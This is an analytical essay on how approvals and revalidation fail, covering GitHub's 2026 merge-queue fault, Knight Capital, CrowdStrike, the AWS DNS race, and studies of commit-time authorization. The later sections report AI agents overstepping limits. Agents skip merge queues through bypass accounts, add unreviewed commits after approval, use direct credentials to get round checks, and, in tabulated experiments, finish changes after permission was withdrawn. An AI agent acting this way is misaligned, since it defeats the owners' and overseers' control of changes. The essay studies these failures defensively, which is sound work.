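A merge queue provides revalidation, repeating validation against the state that exists just before the change takes effect. It can also serve as an executor separate from the author. If only the queue can write to the main version, neither people nor agents need that permission, and an agent's own work has to go through the same tests as everyone else's.

Neither of these establishes that anyone wants the change. Bors starts only after a reviewer has approved the change, so it assumes the change is authorized. The cut in log retention from 90 days to 7 would pass any queue, and revalidation would show only that the new setting works with the other changes that landed that day.

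How much a merge queue controls depends on its settings and on who has permission to bypass it. In *GitHub Merge Queue*, the programmer matklad complains that it is impossible to tell which checks GitHub's queue enforces, and that teams typically switch it on and later discover that it merges everything without any checks. According to GitHub (2026), a program can use the site's new merging interface to put a pull request in the queue or to merge it directly, and can bypass the rules if its account has permission. An agent given such an account can therefore skip the queue.

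Bors let a reviewer give the author permission to merge one particular pull request, a feature matklad misses in GitHub's merge queue. This suited the common case in which a reviewer wants only a few small corrections and doesn't want to look again. The permission is a standing authorization limited to one pull request, and it relies on trust because the author can change more than the reviewer asked for. Whether to extend that trust to an agent is part of the larger question of who approves agents' pull requests.

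### GitHub's failure of 23 April 2026

For more than four and a half hours on 23 April 2026, GitHub's merge queue removed finished work from the main versions of customers' code. The fault occurred when a project used squash merging, which condenses all the commits (saved steps) of a pull request into one, and the queue was merging a group of two or more pull requests. GitHub explained that a merge could then undo changes from pull requests that had landed before it. The company counted 658 affected repositories and 2,092 affected pull requests.

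In an analysis quoted by the trade news site The Stack, GitHub attributed the failure to new code that changed how the merge base was calculated for merge queues. The merge base is the version of a file from which the two versions being combined both started. If a line is missing from one version, Git needs the base to determine whether one side added the line or the other deleted it.

A simplified example shows how merging with the wrong base deletes work. Pull request A adds a timeout to a settings file. Pull request B adds a help page and starts from the same old version, so its copy of the settings file has no timeout. A lands first. If Git then merges B using the old version as the base, which is correct, it treats the timeout as A's addition and keeps it. If a program instead sets the base to the version that already includes A, Git treats the timeout's absence from B as a deletion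 and removes it. Squash merging then puts the removal and the new help page into a single commit under B's name.

Trunk's *What Happens If a Merge Queue Builds on the Wrong Commit* gives an example of the damage. Reviewers had approved a pull request that added 29 lines and removed 34, but the commit that landed added 245 and removed 1,137. Trunk sells a rival queue, so it has an interest in making GitHub's look bad.

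GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026) dates the first bad merges to 16:05 UTC. GitHub opened an investigation at 19:50, announced at 19:58 that it had found the cause, and stopped the bad merges at 20:43. Nearly all of the delay in finding the cause was therefore in noticing the fault, and customers were the ones who noticed it. The site and the queue were running, and each merge was reported as successful. GitHub said its automated monitoring missed the fault because it affected the correctness of merges rather than the availability of the service.

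The customers' own tests could easily miss it too. A merge that undoes an earlier pull request may remove a new feature along with its tests, and the remaining tests then pass. The damaged code was internally consistent, in Clark and Wilson's sense, but no longer matched what the team had built.

GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, called the fault an edge case that the company's tests had not covered. He said it affected 2,804 of the more than four million pull requests merged that day, or about 0.07%. GitHub later lowered that early count. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that Can Duruk, an engineer at Modal, one of the affected companies, said choosing such a huge denominator felt "very dishonest". Duruk has a point, since most of those merges were never at risk, so the share among grouped squash merges must have been higher.

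All commits remained in storage, so customers could recover their work, but GitHub could not safely repair every repository automatically. Teams searched their histories, reverted the bad commits and restored the missing ones one at a time. The loss would have been permanent without Git's record of past versions, which served as the log that Clark and Wilson's rule C4 requires.

The new code was also running by mistake. GitHub had written it for an unreleased feature and meant to keep it behind a feature flag, a switch that leaves installed code inactive until someone turns it on, but the flag did not cover all of it. GitHub had thus put a change into effect before anyone had decided to release it, in a production system that executes changes for thousands of other organizations.

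### Tying approval to what lands

The reviewers in Trunk's example authorized adding 29 lines and removing 34. They did not authorize removing about 1,100 more, even though the pull request had a green tick. An approval is useful as a control only if something compares the content a person approved with the content the executor applies.

The code that gets merged can differ from the code that was reviewed, because an agent may keep adding commits after its reviewer has finished reading. PHP Boy Scout's *The forge said yes and did something else* (2026) describes a test of four code-hosting systems by a programmer whose agents write most of his code. In each system he opened a pull request, added a commit, and asked for a merge on the condition that the branch still ended at the old commit. GitLab, GitHub and Gitea rejected the request. Bitbucket merged the newer, unreviewed code, even though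 he tried ten ways of naming the old commit in the request.

The result was different for merges scheduled to happen once the tests pass. GitLab cancelled the merge as soon as someone added a commit. GitHub and Gitea checked the condition only when the merge was scheduled, then merged whatever version passed the tests. On those two platforms, an agent could get approval for one version, have the merge scheduled, and then add code that merges without anyone reading it, unless the project has a separate rule that cancels old approvals.

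A merge queue makes exact matching harder, because the combined version that will land doesn't exist yet when the reviewer approves. Under the strict rule from the UT Austin lecture, an approval covers one effect on one state of the system. Each merge would then cancel every approval behind it in the queue, and nothing would ever land on a busy project. In practice, queues use a looser rule, where the approval covers the edit and the tests check it against the code it will merge into. GitHub's *Stacked pull requests generally available* (2026) applies similar reasoning to chains of small pull requests that depend on each other, where approvals now stay in place for code that hasn't changed.

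The looser rule is reasonable for most code, but it fails when a change to the surrounding code or settings alters what an edit means. In the earlier example of the 30-day retention setting, suppose the unit really is days when the heads of security and legal approve the edit, but a change ahead of it in the queue switches the unit to hours. The edit lands exactly as they read it, and revalidation won't catch the problem unless a test checks the resulting retention period. For changes that destroy data, it is worth returning to the strict rule and asking for approval again whenever the relevant settings have changed.

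The April failure shows that the queue itself needs checking. GitHub promised more tests of what its merges produce, to catch such faults before a release. Customers can also run a short script after each merge that compares the main version before and after, and raises an alarm if the difference isn't the one the reviewer approved. Even comparing line counts would have caught the April fault, because the reviewer had approved 34 removals and the merge made 1,137. The script should not reuse the queue's calculation of the merge base, or it may repeat the same error.

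It should also read the code that landed rather than trust the executor's report. When PHP Boy Scout asked GitLab to merge without squashing on a project whose settings required squashing, GitLab squashed the commits and still reported success.

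## Two faulty releases: Knight Capital in 2012 and CrowdStrike in 2024

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes of unintended trading. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a computer security company, sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Both companies meant to make these releases, so missing permission doesn't explain either accident. At Knight, one server was running different software from what the firm had decided to install, much as GitHub's merge queue put code into customers' projects that no reviewer had approved. CrowdStrike released the update it intended to, but the check it ran beforehand could not detect the fault.

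### The eighth server

Knight carried out about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight was adapting SMARS to a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors that would start on 1 August. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a legal order from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how the release went wrong.

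SMARS had an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter added up the shares traded for each customer order and stopped Power Peg from sending more small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without retesting Power Peg. The feature could still start, but the counter no longer stopped it.

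For the stock exchange's program, Knight reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that used to switch on Power Peg. The firm planned to delete Power Peg in the same release, so that "yes" would start the new code instead. Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over several days, starting on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On that server, "yes" still started Power Peg. No second technician reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a review.

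When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth sent out small orders without stopping. Engineers looked for the cause while the system kept trading. At one point they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, and flagged orders then set off Power Peg there too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 customer orders had turned into more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order. The firm held $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

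### Limits that nothing enforced

Knight had several controls on orders before they reached SMARS, but the SEC found that it had no adequate control immediately before orders went to the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. A price cap did not apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

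The unwanted shares accumulated in an account that had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to any control that could stop orders. Knight's long and short positions together grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million per second on average. At that rate, an enforced $2 million limit would have stopped the router within a second. The trading was probably uneven, and the account also held other positions, but even a $200 million limit would have stopped the router at about 3% of the final total.

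Knight's staff had poor monitoring tools. The main program displayed positions without the limits, fell behind in heavy trading and raised no automatic alarms. At 8:01 that morning, another system had begun sending emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", and 97 of them arrived before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

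Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a 2010 rule on market access. Daniel Hawke, who headed the SEC's market abuse unit, said brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. The SEC also criticized Knight's lack of procedures for installing code and responding to incidents. Some trading rules cover who must authorize a deployment, but this case was mainly about limiting risk.

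### Whether a second technician would have caught it

The SEC wrote that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have revealed the missed server and averted the losses. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, a post on his blog, Kitchen Soap, the engineer John Allspaw warned against treating the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident. The SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with a rule, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

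Allspaw mainly objects that claims about what a second technician would have caught are counterfactuals. They describe something that did not happen and don't explain why the first technician believed all eight servers were done. Allspaw wanted to know what had made the technician confident, perhaps a dashboard or some other feedback from the installation. The answer affects the remedy, because if a deployment tool had wrongly reported success, a second technician reading the same report would have made the same mistake.

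He also objected to judging controls by their results. The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed", and Knight's would have seemed reasonable to its staff the day before the accident. Even the disastrous removal of the new code was an ordinary response, since engineers often return to the last working version when a release fails. To show that review has limits, Allspaw cited the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who had chaired a review of the Space Shuttle's software. Her committee found worrying gaps even though NASA was spending $100 million a year on maintaining the software.

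A reader signing as JC replied that the criticism did not depend on hindsight, because the SEC had required limits in 2010, long before the accident, at the point where orders enter the market. Allspaw answered that the rule lets each firm choose "appropriate" thresholds, and that ten firms would choose ten different ones.

JC has the better argument about limits, and Allspaw has the better one about the second technician. The SEC's order doesn't contain enough to settle whether another person would have noticed the eighth server, because that depends on what he would have looked at. An enforced limit on the router's output requires fewer assumptions, because it stops the orders whatever the cause, even if nobody understands it. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly kept using test data after an exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight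 fixed that system without asking broadly whether its other systems could send bad orders.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, includes a program called a sensor that runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a crash stops the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), published five days after the outage, describes two kinds of update. New sensor code went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. "Rapid Response Content", which defines the behavior patterns the sensor looks for, was not released in stages. CrowdStrike treated it as configuration data, so customers who had chosen to run an older sensor still got the newest content.

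The fault began with a sensor version, released in February 2024, that gave CrowdStrike's analysts a new template for describing attacks that misuse a channel between Windows programs. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template's definition had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Analysts could fill each field with a specific pattern or a wildcard, which matches anything. As long as the last field held a wildcard, the sensor did not need the missing value, so the mismatch caused no problem.

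All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in field 21, as did the four updates that CrowdStrike based on the template in March and April. On 19 July the company released two more, one of which had a specific pattern in field 21. A program called the Content Validator checked that update against the template's definition, which allowed 21 fields, and passed it. On customers' computers, the sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read invalid memory and crashed Windows. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) reports that the company's engineers found the same kind of memory error when they examined crash reports.

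CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and emergency call centers. The insurer Parametrix estimated the losses at $5.4 billion, which Representative Eric Swalwell quoted at a congressional hearing that September.

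Withdrawing the update protected computers that connected later, but it did not repair those that had already crashed. At first someone had to fix each machine by hand. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online a week later.

### A pass that served as permission

CrowdStrike gave three reasons for releasing the update: the tests in March, trust in the validator and the success of earlier updates. None of these covered a specific pattern in field 21. The earlier updates used a wildcard there, so no number of successful releases would have exposed the missing value.

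The validator had a related weakness because it compared the update with a written definition and never ran it in the sensor, the program that would read it on customers' machines. The update and the definition agreed, which is internal consistency in Clark and Wilson's sense, but neither matched the sensor. The validator's result was therefore wrong from the start, whereas the check behind the AWS outage of October 2025 had become outdated.

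At the hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), Representative Mark Green asked whether an AI or a person had decided to launch the update. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, replied that AI was not responsible and that the release was part of a standard process. The company sent out 10 to 12 such updates a day, each to all customers in one session. CrowdStrike had in effect given any content that passed the validator standing authorization to go to every customer at once.

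Outside approval did not prevent the failure either. Microsoft had tested and certified the sensor's kernel driver, but it never saw the content file, which arrived later. David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, explained in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft's Take on Kernel Access and Safe Deployment Following CrowdStrike Incident* that only CrowdStrike knew how to interpret the file.

In Clark and Wilson's terms, the sensor was a certified procedure and the content was data. The sensor broke their rule C5, which requires a procedure to handle any input safely, because it did not check that a 21st value existed before reading it. On 25 July CrowdStrike added that check. It also changed its build tools to compare the number of fields with the number of values. It began testing every field with specific patterns and testing every new update before release.

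### Staged release

Congress was most interested in staged release, a remedy that sends a change to a small group of machines first and extends it to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike calls the groups rings. An update first has to pass a canary test, which is a trial on a small number of machines. It then moves from ring to ring, waiting in each while the company collects data on crashes, false alarms and slow performance. If the data look bad, CrowdStrike withdraws the update.

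Releasing an update in stages limits the harm from faults that nobody thought to test for. If CrowdStrike had stopped after a first ring of 1% of the 8.5 million computers, about 85,000 would have crashed and the rest would have kept working.

Rarer faults need larger rings. If a fault crashes one machine in 10,000, the chance that at least one machine in a ring of *n* crashes is:

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

That is about 10% for a ring of 1,000 machines and over 99% for a ring of 50,000. A person or program then has to distinguish that crash from ordinary ones. The first ring must also include the same kinds of machines as the later ones, because a fault that affects only hospital equipment won't appear on a software company's laptops.

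Knight also staged its release, but this did not help. The firm installed the code over several days, but no flagged orders arrived until 1 August, so nothing triggered the old code on the eighth server before then. For staging to work, each stage has to put the new code to real use. Even a trial with a handful of orders would have been risky at Knight, because a single flagged order could set off an endless stream of trades. A cap on the router's output would have limited the harm more reliably than a cap on the number of customers.

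Staging also delays security updates, so machines go without the latest protection while attackers remain active. Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that customers can now receive content early, receive it at general release, delay it or refuse it, and that CrowdStrike cannot override their choice. CrowdStrike reported in *One Year Later* (2025) that customers could also lock machines to a particular version of the content and set separate schedules for test computers and critical systems.

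Swalwell pointed out that the industry had faced this problem in 2007, when Symantec, another security company, crashed its customers' computers with a faulty update and then began releasing updates in increments. Microsoft now requires members of its program for antivirus companies to release updates gradually to successive groups of computers, called rings, and to monitor the results. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), in which Microsoft describes these requirements, quotes CrowdStrike as saying it has met the new standards. Weston considers safe deployment the best tool for preventing outages, more important than whether security software runs in the kernel.

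### What another approver could have done

Any estimate of what would have prevented these accidents is also counterfactual, but some depend less on how a person would have behaved.

| Control | Knight | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| A second person approves the change | Little help, since the new code worked | Little help, since the update had passed its checks and looked routine |
| A comparison of installed files with intended ones | Would have shown old code on the eighth server | No help, since machines had the intended file |
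| A trial on the real program before release | Would have helped only if it included the eighth server | Would have crashed a test machine, if the trial triggered the new pattern |
| Release in stages | Did not reveal the fault | Would have spared most machines |
| An automatic limit where the harm occurs | A cap on orders would have stopped the trading | A length check in the sensor would have prevented the crash |

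Knight had no one to check what was actually on the servers. Such a check validates the installation and needs no authority over the release. A short script could do it by computing a fingerprint of the code on each of the eight servers and keeping the flag off unless all eight match. The script has to read the servers directly and work from a complete list of them, or it may repeat the technician's mistake.

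A person who approved each CrowdStrike update would have faced about 4,000 requests a year, nearly all of them harmless. On 19 July, that person would have seen a successful validation and a template with a good record. They would have had a reason to stop the update only if they knew that the last field had never held a specific pattern, and a test of that field would have found the fault with less effort.

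Separate approval would have been more useful for CrowdStrike's policy of letting content go to every customer at once than for individual updates. Someone responsible for keeping customers' computers running could have asked what would happen if the validator was wrong. CrowdStrike staged code but not configuration, although a bad file of either kind could crash the same machines. It would have been better to decide which updates to stage based on how much damage they could do.

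Customers were also entitled to decide when their own computers changed. Before the outage, a hospital could choose when to install updates to the sensor's code, but not updates to its content. Its IT department would not have found the mismatch by reading the update. With control over timing, though, it could have protected the operating rooms by updating them a day after the office computers, even if nobody understood the fault. Such a delay works only if other machines get the update first and CrowdStrike acts on what happens to them.

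### If an agent had made the release

No AI agent took part in either accident, but one could easily make the same mistakes by updating only seven of eight servers or trusting a test that never covered the new case. An agent might also be better than a tired technician at dull work such as comparing files or testing every field. Either way, the company needs evidence from the servers themselves.

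Automatic limits also work well for agents because they don't depend on who made the mistake. They matter more as the number of changes grows, since people already couldn't give much thought to each of 10 or 12 updates a day. But the agent must not be able to change the limits. Knight's technician had no reason to raise a trading limit, but an agent told to get orders flowing again might do so if it had permission to edit the settings. An agent that handles incidents could also repeat Knight's failed repair in seconds, so a rollback needs validation like any other change.

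The two cases provide little evidence about changes that nobody wanted. Knight's technician and CrowdStrike's analysts were doing their assigned work, but the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested sometimes went beyond what the user had permitted. Someone who would have approved CrowdStrike's update might well stop an agent from deleting a database, because that mistake is visible in the request.

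Staged release also helps less when a change is permanent or its harm appears late. CrowdStrike's fault appeared within minutes on any machine that used the new pattern. But if the company in the log example cut its retention period for one customer first and watched for a week, it would see lower storage costs and no errors. The damage would appear only when someone needed the missing records, perhaps months after the change had reached every customer. The company would do better to ask the head of security before making a deletion like that.

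## The AWS outage of October 2025: a check that had gone out of date

In the outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19 and 20 October 2025, a program acted on the result of an earlier check that had been correct at the time but was now out of date. The result from CrowdStrike's validator, by contrast, was wrong from the start. AWS rents computing power and storage to other companies. The fault began in its Northern Virginia region, in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services need in order to run. Ordinary automation caused the outage, which was unrelated to an incident involving Amazon's coding agent Kiro.

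AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence of events. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, later gave more details at the company's re:Invent conference, and Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* provides a transcript.

### One program plans, three apply

To connect to DynamoDB, a customer's computer first looks up the service's name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a numeric address. In each region, hundreds of load balancers spread DynamoDB requests across servers. AWS has to update the DNS records whenever it adds capacity or a machine fails.

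AWS split this work between two components. The DNS Planner watches the load balancers and writes plans, text files that list which load balancers should receive traffic and in what proportions. The DNS Enactor, the executor, picks up the latest plan and writes it into Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three copies of the Enactor run in separate groups of data centers, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

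Howard still recommends this split. The Planner depends on several less reliable services, but if one of them breaks, at worst no new plan appears and the existing addresses stay in place.

Two safeguards coordinated the Enactors. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It also needed a lock for each endpoint (a name that customers connect to). The lock was a DNS record naming the Enactor that could currently write. Each batch of writes began by deleting and recreating that record, and Route 53 rejected the whole batch if the record had changed in the meantime.

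At the moment of writing, the system therefore revalidated who held the lock, but not whether the lock holder's plan was still the newest.

### How an old plan replaced a newer one

The plan numbers below are based on Howard's illustration, reduced to two Enactors.

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110 and confirms that it is newer than the last plan applied.
2. A tries to get an endpoint's lock, but another Enactor has it. A waits and tries again, fails several times in a row, and falls far behind.
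3. The Planner keeps producing plans. Enactor B takes plan 145 and quickly applies it to every endpoint.
4. B starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 145, because AWS doesn't want to run out of DNS records.
5. A finally gets the lock for DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and installs plan 110 over plan 145. Its check from step 1 is now stale.
6. B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because of its age. Plan 110 is now the active plan, so every address for the endpoint disappears with it.

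From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, anyone who looked up DynamoDB in Northern Virginia got an empty answer.

The next plan should have repaired this almost immediately. But each update also set a rollback record, which pointed to the previously active plan so that an operator could return to it. That plan no longer existed, and the software couldn't handle a pointer to a missing plan. Since Route 53 had to accept both changes or neither, no Enactor could install a new plan until engineers intervened.

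Shortly after AWS published its summary, Gergely asked in *What caused the large AWS outage?* why one Enactor had slowed down and why a clean-up would delete records that were in use. Howard explained in his talk that the Enactor had repeatedly failed to get the lock, and he conceded that AWS's phrase "unusual delays" had been too vague. The clean-up seems to have deleted the records because it chose what to delete by age, and because nobody had imagined that such an old plan could be in use.

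### Fourteen and a half hours

Engineers traced the problem to DynamoDB's DNS by 12:38 a.m. One alarm had directly indicated the cause, but the responsible team took 15 minutes to find it among the hundreds they had received. Many of their repair tools relied on the Enactor, which had broken. They restored the addresses at 2:25, and customers could connect again by 2:40.

Other services took much longer to recover. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, keeps a lease on each physical machine and needs DynamoDB to renew it. Many leases had lapsed during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, EC2 tried to renew so many that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and at 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting new work and restarting the lease managers. Later, new servers went into service before their network settings had arrived. Health checks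 then failed on working machines, and automation took them out of use. The last of the main disruptions ended at 2:20 p.m.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that DownDetector, a site that tracks outages, received over 11 million user reports about more than 2,500 companies. The German broadcaster DW called the outage the most significant internet disruption since the CrowdStrike failure.

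AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It had a validated fix by 22 October and had installed it in every region by 28 October. Howard said a team could run a unit test of this code a million times without hitting the fatal sequence, so the engineers built a formal model, a mathematical description that a program searches for bad states. With it, they found that the original design had been correct and that later changes had introduced the race. As Surfing Complexity (2025) points out, a model built at the design stage would not have caught the fault. A proof about the first version would have been out of date once the later changes were made.

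### Why separate programs were not enough

The Enactors could apply only plans that the Planner had made. One of them still caused the outage by applying a plan that the Planner had long since replaced. Separating planning from execution controls who chooses the addresses, but it doesn't ensure that the choice is still current when an Enactor applies it.

Security engineers call this gap "time of check to time of use". Revalidation at either of two moments would have prevented the outage. Enactor A could have compared its plan with the active one before writing, or B's clean-up could have confirmed that plan 110 was inactive before deleting it. The second check was more valuable because Howard said the system was built to tolerate a return to an older plan, but it could not tolerate having no addresses.

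Comparing just before the write shortens the gap but doesn't close it, because another program can still act between the two. To close it, the comparison and the write have to be atomic, meaning they happen as a single operation. AWS's lock suggests one way to do this. Suppose Route 53 also holds a record containing "last applied: 145", and every batch must begin by deleting that exact record and creating one with its own number. Enactor A reads 145, finds that its own batch, 110, is older, and stops. If A had read "109" just before B's update, it would try to delete a record that no longer exists, and Route 53 would reject the batch.

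A merge queue does something similar by merging the exact version it tested. For other systems, *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) notes that closing the last gap requires the receiving service to support such conditional writes. An agent's operator can't add that support to someone else's service.

### Approvals that an agent read earlier

An agent may read an approval, spend an hour editing and testing, and only then make the change. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) reproduces something close to the AWS race with live models. One session read a protected file and queued a change to it for approval. A second session got its own approval and saved a newer version of the file. The first session's change was then approved. Nobody had revoked that approval, and the dispatcher (the program that runs an agent's commands) rechecked the requester, the file and the type of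 operation. It did not check the file's version, so it overwrote the newer version. This was a single run, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

The permission itself can also change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes an agent that gets a trading order approved and queues it. Before a worker submits the order, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. A worker that treats queued orders as approved will still submit it.

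Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a remedy called commit-time authorization. At the moment a change takes effect, at least one complete justification for it must satisfy five conditions:

- Someone entitled to do so has given permission for this exact effect and has not withdrawn it.
- The facts behind the permission, such as the version of a file, are still true.
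- Any steps that had to come first, such as a second review, are complete.
- The change about to happen has the same target, operation and content as the approved one.
- Nobody has cancelled or replaced the agent or the line of work that is making the change.

A policy can leave out the second, third or fifth condition where it doesn't apply, but never the first or fourth.

The conditions must all hold for the same justification. Suppose the head of security approves cutting log retention to 30 days when the settings file is at version 7. The file moves to version 8, and she approves the cut again for that version, but later withdraws only the second approval. A program that checks each condition separately will find a live approval (the first) and an approval that matches the current version (the second), so it will let the change through even though no live approval covers version 8.

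If one service holds both the approvals and the data, it can check the conditions and write the change in one atomic operation. Otherwise, the approval service can issue a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact change. The service that holds the data uses up the reservation as it writes the change. But a reservation remains usable until it expires, even if the approver withdraws the original permission. Similarly, in the GitHub trial in *Matoi* (2026), revoking a permission locally can't recall a request that has already been sent.

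### Advisories and experiments

To find out whether real products have this problem, Santos-Grueiro reviewed 17 published security advisories about flaws in three agent products, all since fixed. In five, an approval still counted after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of a script. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the product did, for instance because the approval screen left out part of a command. Rechecking for changes would not have helped in those 12 cases, because nothing had changed. They call for the fourth condition, an exact match between the approved change and the actual one. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern a single product, so the counts are weak evidence of how common either failure is.

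The largest experiment with agents at work tested five models on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an updated record. The instructions allowed the agent to make the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a condition. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent finished the task without valid permission, on a service that did not check for it.

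| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. The first column makes the models look worse than it should, because in 22 of the 36 cases the agent had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, an ordinary read would have revealed it, but the models still went ahead in roughly 55% to 93% of the runs they answered. The last column is more informative. GPT used the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs and almost stopped making unauthorized changes, while the other models used it after the change in at most half of their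 runs.

A notice works well for the stronger models, but an approver can withdraw permission after the agent last checks. In another test, agents fixed bugs in a real software library and published the result. GPT, Fable and Sonnet made 12 attempts to publish to production after the owner had silently withdrawn permission. The code passed its tests every time, and a service that checked only the state of the code accepted all 12 attempts. A service that also checked permission at the time of the write rejected all 12.

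The last result, zero unauthorized changes, was certain in advance because the service enforced the same rule that the experiment used to define an unauthorized change. The comparison with weaker checks is more informative. When a program reread the approval shortly before writing, it caught permissions that had already been withdrawn but missed every one withdrawn between the reread and the write.

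Computer-checked proofs establish that, in a mathematical model of the design, no change takes effect without a complete and current justification. They rest on several assumptions:

- Every protected change passes through the checking service.
- The check and the write are atomic.
- The services that issue permissions report them honestly and never reuse an identifier.
- The policy lists every fact that matters.

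The proofs cover the model, not the Python programs that implement it. The first assumption is easy to break, because an agent with direct credentials can bypass the check. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) tested this with eight changes made this way. The system's own records showed none of them, while an independent outside log showed all eight. The last assumption fails in cases like the missing 90-day rule for logs.

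### Approvals that expire while the system changes

Atomic checks suit files and databases, where a program can briefly keep the data from changing, but no program can do that with radio interference or customer demand. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studies systems in which a controller keeps adjusting to changing conditions like these and an AI model has to approve each adjustment. If the model takes two seconds to answer and the system updates every quarter of a second, the approval is based on conditions from eight updates earlier.

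They used five simulated systems: a wireless sensor network, a tuner for cloud workloads, an online marketplace that repairs itself, an image-recognition service that switches between models, and a job scheduler. They checked each proposed action against a fixed rule, such as packet loss of at most 10% in the sensor network, then applied the same rule to the same action eight steps later. By then, between 3.4% (job scheduler) and 24.7% (cloud tuner) of the approved actions no longer passed, even though there was no attacker and the original check was correct.

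Their remedy gives each approval a lifetime, up to a maximum, based on how close the system is to the limit and how fast it has been moving:

lifetime in steps = distance from the limit ÷ average recent change per step

Suppose packet loss is 6%, 4 percentage points below the limit of 10%, and has recently changed by about 0.4 points per step. An approval then lasts 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 steps, so one that is eight steps old is still valid. If packet loss has been changing by one point per step, an approval lasts only four steps, so the same approval has expired and the system uses a fallback action. With this rule, expired approvals fell to between 0% and 1.8%.

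Part of that drop could come from approving less. The researchers tested this only on the sensor network, where the rule eliminated expired approvals and left the simulator's performance score unchanged at −960. Stricter rules lowered the score, to −1,050 for one based only on the distance from the limit and to −1,200 for one that rejected every approval past a fixed age. However, the score was also −960 with no expiry rule at all, when 24% of approvals were stale, so by this measure the stale approvals had done no harm.

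The main experiment used the fixed rule as the approver, to isolate the effect of time. In a separate test on the sensor network, four AI models were the approvers, and 11.5% to 36.8% of the actions they approved were unacceptable eight steps later, though some of those had been unacceptable from the start. Shraga and colleagues say that the lifetime is an estimate and that a sudden jump can make it wrong. AWS's plan 110 would probably have failed even a crude age limit.

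### What late refusal costs

The check takes negligible computing time. Santos-Grueiro compared his checking program with a simpler one that had the same evidence, and found that his added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds on average to the initial check. The whole path took about 50 milliseconds. The delay becomes serious when a refusal sends the agent back to a person for a fresh approval.

Busy targets produce many such refusals. When 16 workers held permission to change the same record, the first write changed the record's version and the other 15 writes failed every time. Overly broad conditions cause more refusals, because an edit to any field cancels an approval that depends on the whole record, even if nobody considered that field. In one set of tests, approvals tied to a counter for the entire service blocked all nine harmless changes, while approvals tied only to the relevant facts let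 all nine through.

A live check also fails when the approval service is down. During the AWS outage, customers worldwide who signed in with a common type of account could not run queries on Redshift, a data-analysis service, because it looked up their permissions in Northern Virginia. An organization has to decide in advance whether its executors should stop when they cannot reach the approval service. Stopping is the safe choice for deleting records, but it could block a repair that would end an outage.

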